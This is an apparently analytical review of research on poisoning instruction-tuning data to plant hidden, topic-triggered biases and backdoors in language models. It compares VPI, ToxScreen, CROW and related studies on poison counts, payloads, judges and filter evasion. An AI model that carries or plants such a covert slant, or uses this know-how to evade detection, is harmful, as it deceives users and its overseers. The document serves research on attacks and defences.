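| Alpaca with extra honest examples on the subject | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Alpaca, unpoisoned but openly told to be negative | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca poisoned by AutoPoison | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| **Alpaca poisoned by VPI** | **44.5** | **72.0** | **32.0** |
| text-davinci-003, no instruction | 0.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
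| text-davinci-003, openly told to be negative | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

For all three subjects, the attack had a larger effect than openly telling the same model to be negative. Alpaca follows instructions poorly, and hundreds of demonstrations taught it the slant better than a sentence in the prompt did. The margin is wide for Biden and OpenAI, but for abortion it is only 6.5 percentage points, or 13 answers out of 200, which could be due to chance.

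The model trained on extra honest examples behaved much like the unpoisoned model on all three subjects, so adding material about a subject doesn't by itself make the model critical of it.

### Why the figures stop where they do

Although the poisoned Alpaca's attack success rate on the Biden questions was only 44.5%, text-davinci-003 gave negative answers to just 44.0% of them when it received the instruction openly. Yan and colleagues treat that second figure as an upper bound on what the attack could achieve, because text-davinci-003 is a stronger model and can see the instruction in every prompt. The poisoned Alpaca did one answer better than text-davinci-003 on Biden, nine worse on OpenAI and four worse on abortion. With 200 questions, the margin of error on each percentage is between six and seven points, so none of these differences means much.

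Many of the questions, such as those that ask for a plain fact, leave little room for a negative answer. The hidden instruction was also mild, since it called for a subtle slant and only where appropriate. A cruder instruction would probably have raised the 44% limit but produced answers that users would find strange. The figure is therefore a limit for this instruction on these questions, not for poisoning in general.

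A simpler reason for the close match is that text-davinci-003 also wrote the answers in the poisoned training pairs, under the same hidden instruction. If the training questions were similar to the test questions, only about 44% of the poisoned answers about Biden would have counted as negative. A model that imitated those answers perfectly would give negative answers close to 44% of the time, as Alpaca did.

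A poisoned model does not always come this close. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues used requests for Python code as the trigger and a harmless extra line of code, which prints the word "pwned!", as the payload. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned model included the line in 39.6% of its programs, compared with 95.7% for text-davinci-003 when it was openly told to include it. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the line is unrelated to the request and can go anywhere in the program, so there is no stable pattern to learn. An unfavourable tone fits naturally into an answer about a politician, which may make it easier to learn.

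OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-003, the model used for the upper bound. It had announced that the model would no longer be available from January 4, 2024, so outside researchers can't repeat this part of the measurement with the original model.

### Why some subjects moved further than others

Negative answers rose by 66 percentage points for OpenAI but by only 22 for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. People have argued about abortion for decades, so that text contains much more about it than about OpenAI, which was a recent subject when Alpaca's underlying model was trained. An attitude learned from less text should be easier to override.

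The ceiling gives some reason to doubt the pretraining hypothesis. Text-davinci-003 produced the same ranking when openly told to be negative, with OpenAI highest and abortion lowest. The attack covered 94% of the distance between the clean rate and that ceiling for OpenAI and 92% for abortion, so the two subjects were about equally easy to attack relative to the ceiling. The hypothesis could still be right, because a long history of debate might hold back both models in the same way. But the ranking could equally come from the questions, if those about abortion more often call for a balanced answer.

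The results for positive steering complicate the hypothesis further. They are percentages of answers that ChatGPT judged positive.

| Subject | Alpaca, unpoisoned | Alpaca poisoned by VPI | Gain in points | text-davinci-003, openly told to be positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 82.5 | 93.0 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| OpenAI | 82.0 | 97.0 | 15.0 | 97.5 |
| Abortion | 35.5 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for Biden and OpenAI to their high clean rates. Abortion had plenty of room to rise and moved by 37.5 points, much further than it moved in the negative direction. If long debate had fixed the model's attitude to abortion, that attitude should have been hard to shift towards praise as well. But OpenAI came closest to its ceiling here too, which fits the hypothesis. A proper test would need many subjects with similar clean rates but different amounts of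 pretraining text. The study has one person, one company and one political issue, which differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

### Answer quality and the choice of judge

An attacker who wants to influence opinion needs the model's answers to remain good. On general instructions unrelated to Biden, GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers from the model poisoned against him at 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the unpoisoned model. On questions about Biden, poisoning lowered the score from 7.3 to 5.3. Text-davinci-003's score fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7, when it was openly told to be negative about him. Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was marking the answers down for bias, and that poisoning had not damaged the model's ability to answer. They also read some of the answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

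The drop in quality later became the basis of their data filter, but its size depends on which model grades the answers. In the first version of the study, Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade quality as well as tone. Its grades for answers about abortion rose slightly under negative steering, from 7.7 to 7.9, while GPT-4's grades for the same comparison fell from 7.4 to 6.4. At the time, the researchers suggested that the drop for the other two subjects might have occurred because ChatGPT gives positive text higher grades.

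Automated judges also miss factual errors. In one published example, the unpoisoned Alpaca describes GPT-3, a language model, as a robot that OpenAI released in 2020, and the answer received 8 out of 10 for quality. An error like this affects the quality scores more than the tone scores, and grading that is generally too harsh or too kind would affect poisoned and unpoisoned models alike. The rise from 0% to 44.5% is much too large to be the result of grading errors. The smaller differences in the study are less certain, because ChatGPT wrote the test questions and graded the tone of the answers, and people may ask different questions and react differently to a slant.

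### How many poisoned examples the attack needed

Yan and colleagues repeated the attack that turned answers about Biden negative, using different amounts of poison. With 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the data, 26% of the answers were negative. The figure rose to about 40% with 52 examples and 44.5% with 520, but was no higher with 1,040. The researchers say that the effect levels off when 1% of the data, or 520 examples, is poisoned, though in another of their experiments 260 examples were enough to reach 44.5%.

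The attack that inserted an extra line of code needed more poisoned examples. It began to work only when they made up 0.5% of the data, or 260 examples, and levelled off at 2%.

On the Hugging Face page for *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, a reader objected to the low numbers, arguing that 0.1% of a training set could be a huge number of examples in practice, difficult to slip into a standard collection and trivial to detect if it came from a contractor. The researchers replied that instruction-tuning sets are small. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 stopped collecting examples of this kind at 27,540, and 0.1% of that is about 28. This answers the objection about quantity but doesn't fully answer the one about detection, since 52 questions about one politician are a lot in a dataset that otherwise has seven. However, the researchers added that people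 would find the bias in individual examples hard to notice.

Percentages can also mislead when datasets differ in size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly changes as the dataset grows, including in fine-tuning. A larger dataset therefore offers little protection if the additional examples concern other subjects, though additional examples about the attacked subject may help.

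### What clean examples on the subject do

To measure this, Yan and colleagues kept the poison at 260 examples about Biden and added between 130 and 520 clean ones about him. The last column of the table, which isn't from their study, shows what would happen if the poisoned model reproduced the mixture of answers it had seen. It is 44.5% multiplied by the poisoned share of all the added examples about Biden.

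| Clean examples added | Poisoned share of added examples | Negative answers, measured | Negative answers, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The measured figures fall slightly faster than the proportional ones, but the differences are only a few points, well within the margin of error. This is consistent with imitation as the explanation for the ceiling. The model is negative about as often as the attacker's source model was when all the added examples about Biden come from the attacker, and about half as often when half of them are honest.

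The proportion of poisoned examples doesn't fully explain the negative rate. With 26 poisoned examples against Alpaca's original seven mentions of Biden, the poisoned share is 79%, so the expected negative rate would be about 35%. The measured rate was 26%, so a couple of dozen examples may be too few for the model to learn the slant fully.

The code attack weakened much faster. With 260 poisoned Python examples and no clean ones, the extra line appeared in 29.3% of programs. With 520 clean Python examples also in the data, it appeared in 1.2%. A fall in proportion to the poisoned share of the Python examples would have left the rate at nearly 10%. Clean code examples apparently did more to suppress the extra line than honest answers did to suppress an unfavourable tone.

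Clean examples are therefore a partial defence, as Yan and colleagues discuss. They note that adding these examples makes training more expensive and that covering every possible target is difficult. A developer can easily add more code in popular programming languages, but can't add balanced material on every controversial subject an attacker might choose.

### Larger models

Yan and colleagues also attacked versions of Alpaca with up to 65 billion parameters. To reduce the resources needed for training, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The poisoning rate was 1% throughout. Each cell gives the percentage of negative answers before and after poisoning.

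| Parameters | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5 → 33.0 | 3.0 → 61.0 | 12.5 → 16.0 |
| 13 billion | 1.5 → 35.5 | 4.5 → 56.5 | 14.0 → 16.5 |
| 30 billion | 1.0 → 39.0 | 5.0 → 65.5 | 11.5 → 21.0 |
| 65 billion | 0.5 → 40.5 | 5.5 → 72.5 | 15.5 → 28.0 |

The largest model was the most affected for every subject, but the effect did not rise steadily with model size, and for OpenAI it dipped at 13 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible unless the attack has already reached its limit.

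The training method mattered at least as much as size. For Biden, the 7-billion-parameter model had a rate of 33.0% with LoRA and 44.5% when the researchers trained all of its weights. That 11.5-point gap is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest models in the table. For abortion, LoRA had almost no effect at 7 billion parameters, 3.5 points compared with 22 for full training. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore be that LoRA teaches the slant less completely to a small model than to a large one. Yan and colleagues trained all the weights only at 7 and 13 billion parameters. At those sizes, the larger model was no easier to steer against a subject, and it was harder to attack with the extra line of code.

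The researchers also attacked one commercial model, gpt-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned version answered 29% of the Biden questions negatively, compared with 0.5% for the clean model, so the attack is not limited to Alpaca. They used this model mainly to test whether asking for unbiased answers would counteract the poisoning.

Alpaca is a weak model by later standards. The unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter version solved 9.8% of the Python test problems, while text-davinci-003 solved 62.8%. A model that barely follows good instructions may also learn differently from bad examples, so percentages measured on it may not carry over to current systems. Two later studies tried the same kind of payload on other models. Bowen and colleagues trained 24 models on data containing hostile answers about Biden and found that larger models were more susceptible on average, except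 in the Gemma 2 family. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports sentiment steering on GPT-4.1 with the full Alpaca dataset.

### Effects on neighbouring subjects

Ordinary testing would be more likely to reveal poison aimed at Biden if it had made the model hostile to politicians in general. Yan and colleagues tested nine related subjects for each attack, with up to 200 questions on each. They scored each subject's similarity in meaning to the target to see whether answers about closer subjects changed more. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of negative answers.

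| Subject attacked | Subject tested | Unpoisoned | Poisoned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Joe Biden | 0.0 | 44.5 | +44.5 |
| | Kamala Harris | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| | Donald Trump | 35.5 | 36.0 | +0.5 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 6.0 | 72.0 | +66.0 |
| | DeepMind | 6.2 | 11.5 | +5.3 |
| | Anthropic | 14.4 | 15.4 | +1.0 |
| Abortion | Abortion | 10.0 | 32.0 | +22.0 |
| | Euthanasia | 7.3 | 10.2 | +2.9 |
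| | Capital punishment | 33.0 | 30.5 | −2.5 |

The payload had little effect on answers about people other than its subject. The result for Harris, Biden's vice president and the person closest to him on the similarity measure, changed by three answers in 200. Across all nine people tested in the Biden experiment, the average change was 0.3 points. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than chance would produce, and some are in the opposite direction to the payload's intended effect.

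OpenAI is a possible exception. Responses about seven of the nine other companies became slightly more negative, and responses about the other two did not change. Those about DeepMind, another AI laboratory and the closest of the nine in meaning, changed the most. A slant that spreads a little to similar subjects would be slightly easier for a developer to notice, but a rise from 6.2% to 11.5% would be hard to see without an unpoisoned model for comparison.

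All of these tests changed the subject of the question. They don't show how the poisoned model behaves when Biden is mentioned only in passing, for example in a request to correct the grammar of a sentence that contains his name, so the exact boundary of the trigger is unknown.

A poisoned model's rate of negative responses can mislead unless it is compared with the clean rate. The model poisoned against Biden was negative about Trump 36.0% of the time, more often than the model poisoned against abortion was negative about abortion, at 32.0%. But the Trump rate was only half a point above its clean rate, while the abortion rate had more than tripled.

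## Why later studies report such different success rates

In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers again trained models to disparage a named subject. Min and colleagues did so in *CROW* to test their method of removing backdoors, and also adapted a related attack from *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, including some that disparage Elon Musk, for other researchers to test detection methods on. Das and colleagues reused Yan and colleagues' training and test questions about Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

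Reported success rates for prompts about a chosen subject range from 38% to 100% in later studies, compared with 44.5% for Yan and colleagues' attack on Biden. The table lists the conditions for each rate, with a dash where a detail is missing.

| Study | Trigger | Payload | Model | Poisoning rate | Judge | Clean rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Entity (Joe Biden) | Negative sentiment | – | – | – | – | 38.09% |
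| Min and colleagues | Topic, adapted from Zhang and colleagues | Probably a fixed label | – | – | – | – | 89.10% |
| Min and colleagues | Fixed phrase ("Discussing OpenAI") | Negative sentiment | Llama-2-7B | – | – | – | 13.79% |
| Min and colleagues | Fixed phrase ("Discussing OpenAI") | Refusal | Llama-2-7B | – | – | – | 98.99% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Entity (Elon Musk) | Negative sentiment | Six models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | 1, 5 or 10%, mostly 10% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | None for an unpoisoned model | 55–100% |
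| Das and colleagues | Entity (three subjects) | Negative sentiment | Llama-2-7B-chat | 5–100% | GPT-5-nano | Grade of 0.13 | No ASR; grades of 0.11–0.61 |
| Das and colleagues | Entity (three subjects) | Positive sentiment | Llama-2-7B-chat | 5–100% | GPT-5-nano | Grade of 0.13 | No ASR; grades of 0.10–0.22 |
| Das and colleagues | Inserted words | Negative sentiment | Llama-2-7B-chat | 5–100% | GPT-5-nano | Grade of 0.13 | No ASR; grades of 0.10–0.37 |

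### The payload

The attack behind Min and colleagues' 89.10% originally did something quite different from slanting answers about a politician. Their first two figures therefore may not show that one subject trigger works better than another, even though one figure is more than twice the other.

Zhang and colleagues studied customised chatbots, such as the "GPTs" that people build on OpenAI's models by writing instructions in plain language. The attacker writes those instructions and includes a malicious one, without poisoning any training data or changing the model. In the version with a topic trigger, the chatbot classifies texts as positive or negative, but it labels every text on a chosen topic, such as world news, as negative. The payload is therefore a single word from a short list. The researchers tested their attacks on six models and five collections of text. On DBPedia, whose 14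 categories range from companies to plants, they report almost perfect success for the topic trigger.

If Min and colleagues kept this payload, their 89.10% measures how often the model gave a text the attacker's label. Zhang and colleagues use chance as their baseline, which is 50% with two labels, so by that measure the attack gained 39 points. The Biden attack gained 38 points if its clean rate was zero, as it was for Yan and colleagues' Alpaca, and the apparent gap between the two triggers would then almost disappear. But if every test text was really positive, a competent classifier would mislabel far fewer than half of them without the attack, so the true clean rate was below 50% and the attack gained more than 39 points.

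The 89.10% may not come from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Zhang and colleagues used SST-2, but its labels record only whether a sentence is positive or negative, so it is poorly suited to a trigger that selects texts by topic. The percentage also doesn't match their SST-2 test set of 800 sentences, where 712 successes would give 89.00% and 713 would give about 89.13%. It matches 891 successes out of 1,000, and the news collection used by Zhang and colleagues includes 1,000 test articles on world affairs. This may be a coincidence, since Min and colleagues could have used other test data.

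The "Discussing OpenAI" attack, which Min and colleagues label "VPI" after a benchmark called BackdoorLLM, adds to the confusion because it doesn't test an entity trigger. On Llama-2-7B, the phrase produced negative sentiment 13.79% of the time and a refusal 98.99% of the time. Someone who mistook one of these figures for the success rate of an entity trigger would conclude that such attacks barely work or that they hardly ever fail, depending on the figure.

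The two success rates are for the same phrase and model, so the 85-point difference between them shows how much the payload matters. Refusals may be easier to plant because they follow a few set patterns, and many models have already learned to refuse harmful requests. Negative sentiment may be harder to plant because it goes against a model's usual manner. One of Min and colleagues' payloads is the insult "You are stupid!", which is much harsher than the mild slant that Yan and colleagues planted.

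Hughes and colleagues compared four payloads on each of six models. The table gives the percentage success rate of the strongest backdoor for each combination. For the first three payloads, the trigger was usually a word or phrase added to the prompt, such as "pls". Only the attack on Musk used an entity trigger.

| Payload | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
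|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | 38 | 82 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 79 |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100 | 15 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Gloomy tone on any subject | 83 | 71 | 8 | 85 | 5 | 75 |
| Negative about Elon Musk | 95 | 97 | 100 | 63 | 92 | 55 |

The easiest payload to plant differed between models. The one-word label worked perfectly on three models but was hard to plant in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which nevertheless gave negative answers about Musk 97% of the time. So Min and colleagues' result on one model doesn't show which payloads are easier to plant in general, even though a short, fixed output sounds easier to teach than a tone.

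Size doesn't explain the Musk figures, since the smallest model scored 95% and the second largest only 55%. The three Llama models all scored at least 95%, so the model family may matter. Bowen and colleagues had also found that a Gemma family didn't follow the general pattern. But Llama is the only family in the table with more than one model, so the effects of family and size are hard to separate.

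The strength of the slant probably explains much of the difference between Yan and colleagues' 44.5% and the higher Musk figures. Yan and colleagues' hidden instruction was mild, and even text-davinci-003 was negative about Biden only 44% of the time when given the instruction openly. The Musk models were trained on blunter material. One published example is a poisoned model's answer to a question about what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla's manufacturing depends on such factories. The answer is that the owner repeatedly promised too much and that the factories have become symbols of his "erratic management style". If almost all the poisoned training answers were this hostile, a model that simply imitated them would have a rate close to 100%.

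The gigafactory prompt also never mentions Musk by name. The model apparently connected Tesla with him and turned its answer towards his conduct. This is a single example, but it suggests that a trained backdoor can respond to more than the name. Yan and colleagues could not have established this with their test questions.

### The number of poisoned examples

Most of the ToxScreen models had a poisoning rate of 10%, ten times the usual rate in Yan and colleagues' Alpaca experiments. But the Musk models were probably trained on far fewer poisoned examples than Alpaca was.

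Hughes and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate neutral prompts about Musk in eight categories: direct, comparative, domain, historical, recommendation, tangential, adversarial and instructional. The answers to these prompts were unfavourable. They also generated 500 clean examples in the same categories about other subjects, with neutral answers, so that the model being trained would learn to answer unfavourably only about Musk. A further 500 ordinary examples from Alpaca preserved its general abilities.

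They had 592 poisoned examples available, but used only as many as each poisoning rate required. If c is the number of clean examples and r the poisoning rate, the number of poisoned examples m is

$$m = \frac{r}{1-r}\,c$$

A ToxScreen training set with all 1,000 clean examples would contain about 10 poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 1%, 53 at 5% and 111 at 10%. Some training sets used fewer clean examples, so they would need fewer poisoned ones to reach the same rate. Yan and colleagues' 1% rate meant 520 poisoned examples. ToxScreen's 10% rate was therefore ten times higher but involved only about a fifth as many poisoned examples.

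A larger supply of poison therefore can't explain why the attack on Musk succeeded more often, but the training schedule might. The Musk models went through their data up to six times, and Hughes and colleagues found that slanted tone took more passes to teach than the payloads on refusals and safety labels. Wan and colleagues had also seen a large effect from extra passes in their James Bond experiment. In addition, the clean examples did nothing to dilute the slant, because they were about other subjects. By contrast, Yan and colleagues more than halved their success rate by adding honest examples about Biden.

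Hughes and colleagues trained models at poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%, but they report only the strongest backdoor for each model, so we can't tell how the Musk attack performed with about ten examples. Taking the best of several runs also raises the success rate, so a typical Musk backdoor may have been weaker than the reported figure. Yan and colleagues' main results, by contrast, come from one fixed setting.

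Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker builds the model, and they tested much higher poisoning rates, from 5% of the training data to all of it. They compared five attacks, three of which use the subject of the prompt as the trigger. The first is VPI, using slanted answers from GPT-4. The second is plain fine-tuning on slanted answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model they attacked. The third is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. It also uses answers from Llama.

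The other two attacks require both inserted words and a question about the subject. The composite backdoor attack (CBA) activates only when several chosen words appear in different parts of the prompt. EmbedX works on the model's numerical representations of words so that real words can act as the trigger.

The table averages GPT-5-nano's negativity grades, rescaled to 0–1, for Biden, OpenAI and abortion when the attacker wanted negative answers. The unattacked model scored 0.13.

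| Attack | Trigger | Writer of the slanted answers | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Subject | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Subject | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Subject | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| CBA | Several inserted words | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Inserted word | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

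Das and colleagues conclude that a higher poisoning rate generally strengthens every attack except EmbedX, but their VPI figures don't support this. VPI's average grade was 0.40 at the lowest rate and 0.39 at the highest. It had apparently reached its limit by 5%, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding that the effect levels off once about 1% of the data is poisoned. The model poisoned with CBA was no more negative than the clean model at 5%, but the attack grew steadily stronger at higher rates.

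Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect until all of the training data was poisoned. The model then had no ordinary examples from which to learn to limit the slant to one subject, so it may have become negative about everything. None of the study's four measures covers the model's tone on other subjects, so the jump from 0.14 to 0.42 is poor evidence of a working backdoor.

The form of the slanted answer affected the results in VPI more than the poisoning rate did. In a second version of the experiment, each poisoned response gave an ordinary answer followed by a slanted one. For abortion at a 5% poisoning rate, this raised the average grade from 0.25 to 0.52, about the same as for Biden and OpenAI. Yan and colleagues had suggested that abortion was hard to steer because the model's earlier training had included so much text about it. But changing the form of the response removed most of the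 gap between the subjects, even though the model and its earlier training were the same. The change could also reflect how GPT-4 wrote the longer answers or how the judge graded them.

### The judge and the denominator

Yan and colleagues divided the number of negative answers by the total number of test questions. Hughes and colleagues leave out answers that don't discuss Musk. Their judge labels each answer as negative, neutral or positive about him, or as not applicable, and the success rate is

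$$\text{conditional ASR} = \frac{\text{negative}}{\text{negative} + \text{neutral} + \text{positive}}$$

If 60 prompts produce 30 answers that discuss Musk, and 27 of those are negative, the success rate is 90% among answers that discuss him but only 45% among all prompts. Counting only the answers that discuss him may have made little difference in practice. The test set contained 60 prompts that named Musk, and all six published success rates are close to a whole number of answers out of 60, from 33 for Gemma to 60 for the largest Llama, as we would expect if nearly every answer discussed him.

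With only 60 prompts, the margin of error for the Gemma model's 55% success rate is about 13 points in either direction. The rates for the three Llama models, 95, 97 and 100%, differ by at most three answers, so they don't show that a larger Llama is easier to attack.

The clean rate is a bigger problem. Hughes and colleagues report rates of 0 to 3% for prompts without the trigger, but these come from the poisoned models' answers to prompts that don't mention Musk. An answer that never discusses him can't count as negative about him, so a low rate is almost guaranteed. It gives some assurance that the poisoned models don't attack Musk unprompted, but it doesn't measure how an unpoisoned model answers questions about him.

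That clean rate could be well above zero. Yan and colleagues' unpoisoned Alpaca was negative in 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump, but in none of its answers about Biden. Musk is also a controversial figure, and some of the test prompts may invite criticism. Hughes and colleagues trained an unpoisoned comparison model for each configuration, but their table of success rates doesn't show how negative those models were about Musk. Without this figure, we can't tell how many of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 97 points are due to poisoning.

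There is also some doubt about the judge in *ToxScreen*. The main text names Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but according to the appendices, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the headline success rates for Musk and the Llama model scored only the search for triggers. A Claude model also wrote the poisoned answers, and a judge from the same family may be especially good at recognising their intended tone. No one has compared the Claude judge's ratings with human ones.

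Das and colleagues report an average grade, not a count of successes. The average is 0.4 whether ten answers each receive 4 out of 10, or four receive 10 and six receive 0. A judge who counts any criticism as success would report 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. Their VPI score of 0.45 for Biden at a 5% poisoning rate is close to Yan and colleagues' 44.5%, but the two numbers measure different things.

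GPT-5-nano's instructions also don't name the subject of the question. It rates the negativity of the whole answer, so an answer about a pandemic or a war may score high even if it treats the politician fairly. The Musk judge counts only sentiment directed at Musk. Rating the whole answer would affect clean and poisoned models alike, but it makes the grades harder to interpret as a measure of bias against a person.

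The highest grade for any attack on Biden was 0.61, from DPO with 5% poison, but the attacked model was damaged. It answered only 21% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, compared with 46% for the unattacked model and about 25% for random guessing. A model this damaged may produce text that a judge finds hostile without having learned any particular view of Biden. VPI left the MMLU score at 46% in every test, so its lower grades are more convincing.

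### Positive slant

The choice of judge most affects the finding that positive slant is hard to plant. Das and colleagues found that VPI lowered the negativity grade from 0.13 to between 0.10 and 0.12 when the attacker wanted praise, and they conclude that positive backdoors are less effective than negative ones. But 0 on their scale means "no negativity", so a neutral answer and an enthusiastic one can get the same grade. Since the unattacked model already scored 0.13, even a completely successful attack could lower the grade by only 0.13.

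Yan and colleagues used a judge that could distinguish praise from neutrality, and for abortion they recorded a larger change under positive than negative steering. In the later study, the effect nearly disappeared even though the questions were the same, so the difference must come from the measure, the model or the training answers. A scale from hostile to admiring would help identify the cause.

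Das and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the judge. They measured how likely the unattacked model was to produce the slanted training answers. For a question x with a negative answer y⁻ and a positive answer y⁺, the likelihood margin is

$$M = \log P(y^- \mid x) - \log P(y^+ \mid x)$$

A margin above zero means the model gives the negative answer a higher probability before any poisoning. They also compared the answers' perplexity, which is lower for less surprising text.

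| Subject | Perplexity of positive answers | Perplexity of negative answers | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

The negative answers were more likely for all three subjects, so training has to change the model less to make it produce them. The margin alone would be weak evidence, because it is summed over all the tokens and so favours shorter answers, but the negative answers also had lower perplexity.

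This account fits Yan and colleagues' results fairly well. OpenAI has the largest margin and moved furthest in the negative direction, while abortion has the smallest margin and moved furthest in the positive direction. But high clean rates could explain the small positive gains for Biden and OpenAI equally well, and three subjects are too few to separate the explanations. The measurements also reflect how GPT-4 or Llama worded particular answers. A model may assign low probability to gushing praise because of its style, even if it tends to describe the subject favourably.

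### What remains for the trigger

Min and colleagues' 38.09% for Biden and the 97% for Musk both come from entity triggers, so trigger type can't explain the gap. Possible causes are the strength of the slant, the training schedule, the choice of the best run and an unknown clean rate. The 85-point difference between refusal and sentiment in Min and colleagues' main tables is due to the payload, because both used the same fixed trigger phrase.

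Das and colleagues made the most direct comparison between kinds of trigger, using the same model, subjects and judge for all five attacks. Across all poisoning rates, VPI had an average negativity grade of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for CBA and 0.22 for EmbedX. They conclude that triggers based on meaning are generally better at producing negative bias. They suggest, but didn't test, that this may be because an inserted word changes only the weights connected with that word, while a subject changes the model more broadly.

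Das and colleagues' own figures suggest that the model used to write the slanted answers also matters. Plain fine-tuning, too, uses the subject as its trigger and differs from VPI mainly in the source of those answers. It averaged 0.21, the same as CBA. VPI's answers came from GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama, and they suspect that this explains VPI's success. When Llama writes the answers, the entity trigger has no clear advantage. At poisoning rates up to 50%, plain fine-tuning was weaker than EmbedX. DPO averaged higher, at 0.29, but some of that came from models that had lost much of their general ability.

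The comparison also covers only one model. Tests of attack strength on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included only CBA and plain fine-tuning, so they don't show whether VPI keeps its lead on a larger model.

Entity triggers look more effective in the ToxScreen results. The attack on Musk had a higher success rate than the general pessimism attack on four of six models, including 92% against 5% for OLMo and 100% against 8% for the largest Llama. Here too, the attacks differed in more than their triggers. The general attack called for dramatic pessimism about any subject, such as how wind power works, and a separate judge checked for that tone. Criticising a public figure may be easier for a model than writing pessimistically about wind power.

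The trigger may matter because some triggers fit their payload better than others. When the trigger is a person and the payload is an opinion of that person, each poisoned example makes sense as a whole, and the model can learn it as a fact about how to discuss that person. A word such as "pls" has no connection with pessimism, so the model has to learn an arbitrary link. Yan and colleagues gave a similar reason for their weaker results with an unrelated line of code. If this is right, an entity trigger would lose its advantage when paired with a payload unrelated to the entity. Wan and colleagues' James Bond experiments are some evidence against this, because Bond's name reliably produced useless answers to unrelated tasks, although those experiments needed many more training examples.

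An experimenter could isolate the trigger's effect by training two models on the same hostile answers to the same number of questions about Musk. One model would see hostile answers to all the questions about him, while the other would see them only when the question also contained an arbitrary word, and honest answers otherwise. The same judge would grade both models and an unpoisoned one. CBA in Das and colleagues' study comes closest to the second condition, but comparing it with VPI doesn't isolate the trigger's effect because a stronger model wrote VPI's answers.

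## What happened when poisoned datasets were screened

There are good theoretical reasons to expect an entity trigger to get past a filter that reads only the input. Some researchers present this as an experimental result. Min and colleagues, for example, write that triggers such as "Joe Biden" look more natural than short inserted strings, "often evading basic anomaly detection". The word "often" suggests that someone ran filters on such triggers and counted the misses.

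Min and colleagues did not test whether a filter would find their poisoned examples. They describe their two subject triggers as highly stealthy, but they cite another paper for the claim about detection. They measured only the attack success rate and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. A good MT-Bench score shows that a user might not notice the backdoor in everyday use, but it doesn't show whether a filter would catch the poisoned data.

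### Tracing the evasion claim

That paper, *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), mainly tests whether poison in one language affects a model's answers in others. The researchers trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages and poisoned a fifth of the examples in one or two of them. In most experiments, the trigger was a fixed phrase, "I like this topic.", translated into the language of the prompt and added to the end of instructions on any subject. The payloads included a hateful reply and a polite refusal.

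ONION, which deletes one word at a time, is the only input-text filter in the paper's main results. The table shows the average attack success rate across the 12 languages with and without ONION.

| Model and payload | Poisoned data | No filter | With ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, hateful reply | Spanish and Indonesian | 61.6% | 51.9% |
| BLOOM, refusal in English | Spanish and Indonesian | 74.7% | 63.0% |
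| GPT-4o, refusal in the prompt's language | French | 99.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, refusal in the prompt's language | Chinese | 99.7% | 82.9% |

The filter lowered the success rate by 10 to 17 points. The averages for BLOOM combine languages in which the attack worked almost every time with others in which it rarely did. Even so, the results are consistent with those of Qi and colleagues, whose own filter worked much better against rare words than against inserted sentences.

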